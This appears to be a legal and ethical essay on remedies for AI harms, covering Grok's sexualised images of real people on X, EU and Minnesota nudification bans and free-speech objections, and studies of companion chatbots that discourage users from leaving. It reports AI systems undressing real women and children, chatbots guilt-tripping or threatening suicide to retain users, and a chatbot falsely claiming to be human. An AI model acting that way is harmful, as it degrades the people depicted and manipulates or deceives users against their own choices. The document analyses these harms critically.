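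Regulators can fine a company without adding up what each victim suffered or needing a victim to describe her humiliation in court. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, a platform that ignored 10,000 valid removal requests could in theory face penalties of about $531 million under the Take It Down Act, although judges must consider how culpable the company was and what it can afford.

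Fines are a good way to deter companies, but they do little to console victims, who do not receive the money and cannot make the regulator act. A government could use fines for deterrence and give victims a separate, modest payment that is easy to claim.

### How often anyone pays

Victims of AI incidents seldom receive compensation, as far as public records show. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified the responses to 1,060 incidents submitted to AIAAIC, a public repository, before December 2024. They found compensation in 65 incidents, or about 6%. The most common response, at 51%, was a public statement from whoever was responsible. Many of these statements acknowledged nothing, since the category includes denials and justifications.

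The study found some form of remedy in 15% of the incidents, but this overstates what victims received because it includes fines, criminal charges and dismissals. Those occurred in 114 incidents, nearly twice as many as involved compensation. In 121 incidents, companies or others removed harmful content or recalled a product, which the researchers counted separately as reform. For someone like the nurse, removing the content may help more than most of the payments would.

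These figures are approximate. A language model did most of the sorting, and its judgments about actions matched those of human coders 87% of the time. With only 65 of more than 1,000 cases in a category, a few dozen mistakes can change the result considerably. The repository also relies largely on news reports, so it misses private settlements, and some of the lawsuits were unfinished. These gaps probably make compensation look rarer than it is.

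The 6% also covers every kind of harm, and several of the payments that Xiao and colleagues describe were for financial harm. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, paid $2.5 million over misleading tipping practices. In one exception, a court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. The study has no separate rate for harms without financial loss, but that rate is unlikely to be higher than 6%, because the people who make degrading pictures are often anonymous or have no money.

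Someone who posts from a throwaway account may be impossible to identify, even if a court orders the platform to hand over its records on him. If the victim does find him, he may be a student with no savings, and liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate harm. A victim who wins a $150,000 judgment against such a person can collect only what he can pay, and the prospect of a judgment will not deter him much. The nurse is better placed than most victims because her colleague can be identified and earns a salary.

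Keren-Paz would also make people who host or view intimate fakes liable. This seems harsh on a colleague who opened a group chat message without knowing what it contained. The case for making hosts liable is stronger, because a platform is easy to find, can usually pay damages, and can take the picture down.

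## Degrading AI depictions and freedom of speech

Victims who cannot find the person behind a picture usually turn to the platform that hosts it. In January 2026, many women found that the social network X was hosting pictures of them made by its own chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X. Users asked Grok's account on X to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

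### The undressing of strangers on X

In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge in images posted by Grok to 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

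The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked some by hand. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the images, or 41%, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised. That implies a total of about three million, which, unlike the reporters' figure, includes images of men and children. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone.

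Neither figure is a count of nude pictures. The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and many users had asked for such pictures. A ban on fake nudes would therefore miss many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

On 8 January, X limited the feature to some paying users. A week later, it said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to make bikini pictures but still dressed women in leotards. Users of Grok's separate app and website could still make sexual images in private.

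Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that X also faced investigations under the EU's Digital Services Act and the GDPR, neither of which requires a regulator to show that anyone lost money.

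Victims also went to court. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists a class action by five children, lawsuits by two Arkansas families, and a lawsuit by a British member of parliament whom users had depicted being drugged for a sexual assault. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims. xAI has begun to sue users who it says got around its safeguards.

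### What victims suffer

In February 2026, three women described their experiences to a committee of Minnesota's legislature. A man they had known and trusted had made sexual pictures and videos of them and dozens of other women, using ordinary photographs. The attorney general's memorandum summarises their testimony, which includes three kinds of harm that can occur separately:

- **Distress.** Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and the effect on her worried her doctors. Jessica Guistolise still has trouble knowing whom to trust.
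- **Withdrawal from public life.** Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. When she goes out to dinner, she looks around and wonders who has seen the pictures.
- **Lost income.** Megan Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt, partly because she was helping to find and warn the other women. Kelly also stopped going to work.

If only measurable loss counted, Hurley would have the strongest claim and Guistolise might have none, even though the same man did much the same thing to both. Hurley's claim would also be larger because she helped other victims.

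Supporters of the bill presented this testimony, so it cannot show how often victims suffer in these ways. Surveys give a better idea of that, but most have asked about real intimate pictures. In an online survey of 3,044 American adults published in 2020, the psychologists Asia Eaton and Yanet Ruvalcaba found that about one in 12 had been a victim of what they called nonconsensual pornography. Female victims reported lower well-being and more physical symptoms than other women. Respondents answered only once, so the survey cannot show that the pictures caused the difference. A fake may also affect people differently from a real photograph.

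Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and reported in 2024 that 2.2% said they had been victims of fakes. Some victims do not know they are victims. Another woman quoted in the Minnesota memorandum learned only after seven months that pictures of her were on several pornography sites, where they had hundreds of thousands of views.

These studies do not establish how much income the average victim of a sexual deepfake loses, which is the data a supporter of measurable loss would most want. A regulator who relied on such a figure would have to guess it.

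### The reasons lawmakers and courts give

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The regulation's preamble describes such images as a form of sexual violence that threatens victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life". Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations for the European Parliament, said people use these tools to humiliate, degrade and objectify others.

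The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A company may not offer a system intended for this purpose, or a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

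A regulator does not have to show that a picture cost anyone money, upset anyone or reached an audience. In case A, it could fine the company that offers the app even if the nurse never learned of the picture. The ban probably does not cover her colleague, because the AI Act's rules for users do not apply to personal, non-professional activity. The nurse would have to seek any compensation under national law.

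German proposals have relied on two rights. In 2024 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, proposed making it a crime to violate someone's right of personality with a realistic digital fake, whether sexual or not. The German Women Lawyers' Association wants sexual fakes classed as offences against sexual self-determination, the right to decide about one's own sexual life. This right is narrower than dignity and describes more precisely what the nurse's colleague did when he put her in a sexual scene she had not chosen to be in. It does not cover a fake recording of someone shouting racist slurs.

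Indian high courts consider both commercial loss and dignity. In a 2025 order for the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, the Delhi High Court reasoned that using a famous person's identity without consent can cause commercial loss and also affect their right to live with dignity. Claimants continue to bring both kinds of complaint together. *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), from November, is a cricketer's commercial suit in the Delhi High Court. Its 19 defendants include social media accounts, apparent sellers of sports shirts, the shopping sites Amazon and Flipkart, and Meta and X. Indian lawyers use the name "Ashok Kumar" for an unknown defendant, as Americans use John Doe.

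A combined claim is convenient for a cricketer, because one order can deal with both a degrading fake and an unlicensed shirt. It is a less useful model for the nurse, because if judges mention dignity only when the claimant's fame also has a market price, nobody learns whether dignity alone would have been enough.

### How dignity can silence critics

The most serious objection to a dignity standard is that powerful people can use it to suppress mockery. Political satirists often intend to humiliate their subjects, so requiring cartoonists to respect a minister's dignity would rule out much of their work.

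Two decisions from the 1980s show that legal protection for degrading depictions varies between legal systems. The German magazine *konkret* published cartoons of Franz Josef Strauß, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig dressed in a judge's robes. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the artist's conviction for insult. Germany strongly protects artistic freedom, but the judges held that the cartoons attacked the core of Strauß's dignity, which no other right can outweigh.

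A year later, the US Supreme Court ruled on a mock advertisement in *Hustler* magazine, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to recall having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury had awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The justices unanimously overturned the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover damages for such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or recklessly failed to check. They worried that jurors allowed to punish "outrageous" speech would punish opinions they disliked.

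The American decision seems better. Nobody who saw the pigs came to believe anything false about Strauß's sex life, and the cartoonist was making a point about Strauß's influence over the courts. The German judges' method is also a problem because, if dignity outweighs everything, the case depends entirely on whether a judge thinks the picture violates it, and the public's interest in criticising a politician no longer counts.

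Officials have used insult laws in much less extreme cases. In November 2024, German police searched the home of a pensioner who had shared a picture of the economics minister, Robert Habeck, in a mock shampoo advertisement that called him an idiot. Habeck had signed a criminal complaint. German law sets a higher maximum penalty for insulting people in political life than for anyone else, the reverse of what one would expect from a theory of equal dignity.

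A French court gave Hervé Éon a suspended fine of €30 for holding up a placard as President Nicolas Sarkozy's car approached. The placard bore a crude insult that Sarkozy had once used on a member of the public. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2013 that the conviction violated Éon's freedom of expression, and France abolished the offence of insulting the president that year. European human rights law therefore offers some protection, but in Éon's case the ruling came five years after he held up the placard.

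### Minnesota's law against nudification tools

The conflict over AI-made pictures has gone furthest in Minnesota. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), 197 legislators voted for the state's ban on nudification tools and one against. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026.

The law applies to companies that let people use software to "nudify" a picture. To nudify is to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part the original did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages.

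xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US constitution. CBS News quotes the company's description of the law as an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Masnick (2026), in *Judge*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for Musk but thinks xAI is largely right. He and the company raise several complaints:

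- The definition of an intimate part includes the groin and the inner thigh, so a picture of someone in swimwear can qualify.
- A company breaks the law even if the person in the picture consented. The legal expert Kathryn Tewson points out that Grok could not turn a photograph of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini at her own request.
- The company can be liable without intending any harm and despite trying to prevent misuse.
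- The law does not exempt art, medicine, journalism or politics.

The attorney general's lawyers replied that xAI provides a tool and that the state is regulating what the tool can do, much as it might ban lock-picking devices. The argument matters because American courts are more lenient towards laws that do not depend on what speech is about. Such a law must serve a substantial interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. A law that does depend on content must generally be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few such laws pass that test.

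The comparison with lock picks is not convincing, because the law seems to depend on content. A court has to look at a picture and see whether it shows an intimate part to decide whether a company has broken the law. The state has a better argument in the scale of the problem, which shows that pursuing users one by one had plainly not been enough. xAI itself said it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material in 2026, even though other laws already punished the people responsible.

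On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the lawsuit continues. He found that the public interest favoured the state and that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him as calling the constitutional issues "complex". He left them for later, so the ruling does not show that such a law is compatible with free speech.

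The federal appeals court for the region put Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on hold on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

xAI had by then changed its product in Minnesota. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, the company said it had turned off nudification there and that its moderation of image-editing requests had risen by more than 10%. Some of those requests were presumably for pictures that nobody would object to. Without knowing how many, we cannot tell how much harmless speech the law cost.

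### Whether narrower rules are enough

Most of Masnick's complaints are about how Minnesota wrote its law, and lawmakers elsewhere have avoided several of these problems. The table compares the Minnesota law with the EU ban.

| | Minnesota | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | Can be covered | Not covered if intimate parts stay hidden |
| Consent of the person shown | Makes no difference | Makes the picture lawful |
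| A company with good safeguards | Can still be liable | Not liable if the safeguards are reasonable and adequate |
| Satire | No separate exception | No separate exception, but cartoonish bodies are allowed |

Minnesota legislators also had a model in their own state's law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing real intimate pictures. Masnick explains that the judges relied on the law's limits: it required intent and a lack of consent, concerned private speech, and exempted uses such as journalism.

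Consent is the easiest of these to defend on the basis of dignity. On Darwall's account of dignity, an adult performer may commission a nude picture of herself. The attorney general's lawyers answered that an adult who wants a nude picture can undress and take one. That is a poor reply to a performer who would rather not undress for a camera, and it lets the state overrule her choice about her own body to protect other women's dignity.

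A company may find it hard to check consent, because anyone can tick a box that says "this is me". The EU requires providers of tools intended for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Providers that cannot build one have to give up the product, and it seems fair that the burden falls on them.

Satire is more difficult. xAI's examples include a picture, which Gizmodo describes, of the politicians JB Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The attorney general's lawyers argued that parody is automatically exempt because the law covers only realistic images, and nobody takes a parody for fact. But the law's test is whether viewers would believe that the *body part* belongs to the person, and they might believe this about Christie's chest while knowing that he does not wrestle. EU legislators were more candid, writing that a depiction can be realistic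 "regardless of the realism of the context".

The lawyers also suggested that a satirist could make the same picture by hand in Photoshop, since the law exempts work that takes substantial human skill. That exemption protects professional artists better than ordinary people, who most need an easy tool to mock a politician.

In July 2025 the American cartoon *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic deepfake of President Trump. He walks through a desert and undresses, and then his penis, which has eyes, begins to speak. The EU ban excludes "physically impossible depictions of a person's body", so this scene would probably be lawful. The same scene without the eyes would probably be unlawful, although its political point would be the same.

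Abusers would exploit an exception for satire. Anyone who made a realistic sexual picture of a female politician could say that he was mocking her policies. The British member of parliament who sued xAI had criticised its owner, so a satire defence could have been tried in that case too. The EU's approach therefore seems right for sexual images. Satirists can't use realistic nudity without consent, but they can still draw the president naked, hire a lookalike or show him clothed and ridiculous. The drawings of Strauß as a pig would also be lawful, since nobody could mistake the pig's body for his.

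The same reasoning does not extend to an open-ended ban on degrading pictures. The objection succeeds against such a ban because officials would help decide what counts as degrading, and the cases of Habeck and Sarkozy suggest how they would use that power.

### Labelled, private and non-sexual fakes

A label such as "made with AI" corrects a false belief, which is all that some victims need. In 2000 a German business magazine ran a satirical picture that put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and slightly stretched his face. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2005 that readers could recognise the joke about the company but would assume his face was unaltered, and that he had a right not to have his features secretly changed. A label would have dealt with most of that complaint.

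A label would do little for the nurse, whose colleagues were never fooled. Someone who argues from dignity should therefore treat a label as relevant when a fake misleads people, but not as an excuse for a sexual fake.

Pictures that nobody shares are harder to judge. Minnesota's lawyers argue that "dignitary harm occurs at the moment of nudification". The testimony supports a more modest claim, that victims can suffer without evidence that the pictures were shared. Kelly stopped going to work because she did not know where the material was, and she would have had the same fear whether or not the man had sent it to anyone. The testimony cannot show whether a picture does harm if its maker deletes it and the victim never discovers it, because victims can testify only about pictures they know of.

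Banning the tool avoids part of this problem. If the law punished every private picture, police would have to search people's phones for files that had not obviously harmed anyone. A regulator can fine an app company without such searches, and doing so prevents both private and shared pictures. Interfering with a business that sells fake nude pictures of strangers is also easier to justify than interfering with one man's fantasies, even if the wrong done by a single deleted picture is slight or doubtful.

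The case for restricting speech is weakest when the picture is not sexual, but some of these fakes are still cruel. Suppose someone uses AI to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf from her photograph and sends the fake to her relatives. She may feel as exposed as the nurse does, yet the picture shows only her hair, so the EU ban does not apply. Adding hair to the list of intimate parts would ban millions of harmless pictures. The woman needs a judge who can consider what the picture meant to her and why someone made it.

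A general right of personality allows this, which is its main advantage over a list of banned images, but it also allowed Strauß to win. Judges can reduce the danger by weighing dignity against the public interest instead of treating it as decisive, and giving people in power much less protection from ridicule than private individuals.

The three bases lead to different results when one detail of the picture changes:

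| The picture | Dignity | Property in one's likeness | Measurable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude, shared | Wrong | Wrong, if the right covers people without fame | Counts only if it costs money or harms health |
| The same, labelled as fake | Still wrong | Depends on the law: the Danish draft usually allows labelled fakes | Perhaps a smaller loss |
| The same, made but never shared | Probably wrong, but hard to justify punishing | Outside a right that covers only publication | Nothing, unless she finds out |
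| Flattering fake of a politician, shared | Usually a minor wrong, more serious if it deceives voters | Wrong | Usually nothing |
| Recognisable, insulting cartoon of a politician | Disputed: wrong for the German court in 1987 | Usually exempt as satire | Usually nothing |

Counting only measurable loss restricts speech least, but that is because it excludes most of what happened on X in January 2026. A property right in one's likeness also conflicts with free speech. The owner can object to any unauthorised use, even a flattering one, so a broad property right could restrict more speech than a narrow ban based on dignity. It would need exceptions for news, biography and satire, and a judge deciding whether one applied would still have to ask why people should be free to portray someone without that person's consent.

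## Manipulation by AI systems

Manipulation is a harder test for all three bases than degrading pictures, because its victims may not notice it and may even be content. The lonely man in case B reads a message from a companion he likes, stays another hour, and might truthfully say that he had a pleasant evening. He may not realize that anyone has wronged him, whereas a woman who finds a sexual fake of herself online knows that someone has wronged her.

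### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They accept that it can cost people money, but consider the damage to autonomy deeper. On this definition, a companion app manipulates the man if it detects from his messages that he is loneliest around eleven at night and, without telling him, saves its appeals for that hour. A guilt trip that he can recognise as one is a less clear case. A defender of the definition could answer that the influence is still covert because the man doesn't know why the company has the chatbot send it.

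In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), the legal scholar describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. His definition does not require concealment. He demonstrates manipulation on his interviewer by saying that he worked on his book for 15 years, has two children and two dogs, and doesn't know how he will cope if readers dislike it. Anyone can see what he is doing, but his children and dogs have no bearing on whether the book is good. The chatbot's message works similarly. A friend's real sadness can be a reason to stay, but the message presumably gives the man only the appearance of one.

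Sunstein's definition fits case B better, but it is so broad that it might also count a child's pleading for one more bedtime story as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but agree far less about which influences are manipulative. They disagree most visibly about nudges, subtle changes such as putting fruit where canteen customers will see it first.

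Persuasion, as distinct from manipulation, gives people reasons and evidence and lets them judge. Coercion restricts what they can do, and deception gives them a false belief. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes a Character.ai chatbot that answered "Yes, I am" in November 2026 when a user asked whether it was human. That answer deceives anyone who believes it. The man in case B knows he is talking to a program and can close it whenever he likes, so the message can make him feel guilty without deceiving or coercing him.

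### Chatbots that discourage goodbyes

Case B is invented, but commercial apps do send such messages. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a language model played the user and said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular companion apps, each time after only four exchanges. Two of the researchers judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps to be manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for well-being.

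The researchers then tested whether the messages work. In May 2025, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once by pressing a button, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving |
|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (comparison group) | 16 seconds |
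| A plea not to leave, because the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| A remark that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds |

The effects ranged from a fairly small 0.38 standard deviations for the plea to a large 1.02 for the remark about one more thing. Neither people's ratings of their enjoyment nor their ratings of guilt explained why they stayed. Curiosity explained the effect of the remark about one more thing, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

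An extra 26 seconds is much less than the hour that the man loses. But the participants were paid strangers who had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and the experiment capped their extra time. In every group, the spread was larger than the average, which suggests that most people left quickly and a few stayed for minutes. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little after such a short time, so their result does not show how guilt affects someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year.

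*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) examined longer relationships through diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had AI romantic partners. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study shows that companions can apply much stronger pressure than a single sad message, but with so few participants and no comparison group, it cannot show how common this is or how much time people lose to it.

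### Persuasion without manipulation

Language models can also change what people believe, but much of this influence may not be manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study that tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that argued for one side, and the rest discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges. For half of those who talked to the model, the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and fear. For the other half, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive.

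On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they had not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the one told to manipulate did no better than the other. But the instruction to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at getting them to switch supplements. The researchers measured these changes right after the conversation, so they don't know how long they lasted.

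In other experiments, on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much information its replies contained, not on whether they were tailored to the person. More than a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of that influence was deception.

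Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to get round a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Supporters of dignity would count process harm as a wrong, while people who count only measurable loss would look for outcome harm. A regulator cannot infer manipulation from the fact that a chatbot changed many minds, or conclude from a failed attempt that nothing wrong happened.

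### The EU ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation when four conditions are all met: a prohibited technique, a distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision, and significant harm that results or is reasonably likely to result. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition.

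The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. An image that flashes by too quickly to notice is subliminal. A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. No human has to intend this, so a chatbot that learned to guilt-trip users from its training data can qualify, although the Commission excuses incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. A technique can also qualify if the victim is aware of the influence but can't resist it. On this point the Commission is closer to Sunstein than to Susser and colleagues.

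The technique must also have the aim or effect of substantially changing what people do. Authorities usually consider an average member of the group the system targets, but they can look at one individual if the manipulation is personalised. An hour's delay on most nights, after the man has said he is going to bed, seems substantial enough.

The company would probably deny that the man's decision was impaired. It could say that he knew the time and knew he had work in the morning. But the Commission's idea of an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour. The man lacks that understanding unless somebody has told him that the message exists to keep him online.

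Case B is most likely to fail the requirement of significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, so the man does not have to lose money. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results. Another is an app that remains lawful because it uses human-like features to keep users engaged without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The examples in *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, are also very different from case B. They include chatbots that promote self-harm or violence.

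The man may have suffered significant harm if he becomes dependent on the chatbot or develops insomnia, but probably not if he is only tired now and then. The Commission mentions insomnia as a physical result of psychological distress, and thinks short-lived effects can matter if they happen often.

### Whether lost autonomy is enough

Lost autonomy alone would almost certainly not count as significant harm. The European Commission writes in its guidelines that manipulative systems fall outside the ban if they are not reasonably likely to cause such harm. The article also already requires an impaired decision, so the harm requirement would add nothing if that impairment counted as the harm. The guidelines do not bind judges, and the Court of Justice could decide otherwise, but it would have to disregard a separate requirement in the text.

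Small harms to many people do not clearly count as significant harm. Although the number of victims is relevant, the Commission says the effects must be "material and significant in each case". Such harms count more readily under the FTC's 1980 statement.

The ban's harm requirement is surprising because the Commission bases the ban on human dignity. It says the aim is to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is almost Kant's phrase. Kant would have thought the harm irrelevant. The newer ban on nudification, in the same article, depends on consent and does not require harm.

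A reasonable explanation for the difference is that a regulator can recognise a sexual image by looking at it, but an appeal to someone's feelings may be manipulation, advertising or ordinary warmth. The harm requirement keeps most advertisements and expressions of affection outside the ban without a precise definition of manipulation. But it also allows a company to manipulate people lawfully as long as it does not seriously harm them.

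The article's next paragraph protects people whom a system exploits because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, but the Commission says loneliness is not such a situation, because anyone can be lonely. EU consumer law is more promising, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. It covers practices likely to make people take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use an online service is such a decision, so the law could protect the man even on the free plan.

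### Enforcement so far

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Most member states consulted for the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and noted that they had little practical experience with it.

The European Commission and national authorities divide responsibility for supervising chatbots, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises chatbots from companies that also built the underlying model and chatbots inside very large platforms. National authorities supervise most others, including a small companion app that runs on another company's model. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary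 Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points.

No authority seems to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act by early December. The Act's first enforcement test, in October, concerned incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Regulators have used other laws against chatbot companies, though not for manipulation as such. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under the GDPR, in a case that involved its age checks. The Italian Competition Authority investigated three chatbot providers over false answers and closed the cases without finding an infringement when the companies made commitments.

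### Case B on each basis

Someone who counts only measurable loss could try to price the man's time. Suppose an hour of his evening is worth €8 and the messages take up 200 hours a year. His loss is then €1,600, minus whatever the conversations were worth to him. If he enjoyed them, the result may be close to zero, and because the chat is free, we can't use a price to tell how much he enjoyed them. So he has a good claim under this approach only if his health suffers or he starts paying for the app. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, but an approach that becomes useful only after such severe harm does little to prevent it.

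A supporter of the property view needs to identify something the company took, and attention is the obvious candidate. Sunstein's *Manipulation* discusses "dark patterns", designs that can trick people into giving up time as well as money, and companies that sell advertisements treat users' time as valuable. But the company can't get the man's attention unless he takes part, whereas Steenberg's employees could cross the Jacques' field without the owners' help. A right to one's attention would also need an exception for every shop window and street musician. If that right worked like other property rights, he could sign it away in the terms of service.

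Data is a narrower candidate. If the man owned his chat history, he could object when the company used it to find his weak moments. This would not cover the messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested, because everyone in a group received the same words. To send one, the company needs to know only that he has said good night, so data ownership would not address most of case B.

On the dignity view, the company wronged the man by treating his decision to go to bed as an obstacle to its revenue. He has a complaint even if he enjoyed the evening, just as the nurse has one even if she never learns of the picture. His contentment still matters. A user who knows how the messages work may like them, and forbidding them to him would be paternalistic. The company could leave the messages off unless he asks for them, which respects his choice better than a complete ban.

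Supporters of dignity still have to say which messages are wrong, and the experiments make this harder. The "one more thing" remark looks the most innocent, yet it kept people the longest and annoyed almost nobody. The crude messages were less effective, and in a later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, needy or coercive wording most increased people's desire to abandon the app. Competition may therefore eliminate the messages that everyone recognises as manipulative while the more effective ones remain.

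In his earlier article *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein says manipulation takes too many forms for the law to regulate it as such, at least in a society that values free markets and free speech. But he thinks the case for legal action is stronger when the manipulator's motives are selfish and the attempt to bypass deliberation succeeds. Both are true of case B. This supports a rule based on a situation rather than a feeling, which would bar a commercial companion from sending a message designed to keep a user there after he says goodbye. The rule would cover the curiosity message as well as the plea, but would not affect friends, novelists or most advertisers. It would need an exception for useful messages, such as a reminder to take medicine.

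### Evidence from the company instead of the victim

The man's own account is poor evidence of whether he was manipulated. He will not complain if he is content, and if he does complain, he may be wrong about why he stayed. Participants in the experiment stayed longer after a guilt-inducing plea, but the guilt they reported did not explain the effect.

The company's records are better evidence. Instructions to the chatbot, its designers' targets, and the measure used to train it can show whether the company meant to prolong conversations. Controlled tests can show whether it succeeded. Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques with the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator could use either kind of evidence for that element. The regulator would still have to show significant harm.

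Suppose a regulator orders the company to withhold the messages from 10,000 randomly chosen users for a month, and everyone else stays an average of nine minutes longer after saying good night. That shows the messages work without any user having to describe their loneliness to a judge. But the average could mean that everyone stays nine extra minutes, or that nine users in ten stay no longer and the tenth stays an extra hour and a half. The regulator should ask for the whole distribution and separate figures on people who chat late at night.

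A test of time spent also doesn't show whether users wanted to stay. The company could ask a random group of users, in the middle of the day, whether they want the chatbot to let them go when they say good night. If most say yes, and the same people stay for an hour when the messages are on, the company has good evidence that it is overriding a choice they made with a clear head. If most say no, its critics should be less sure that it is wronging its users.

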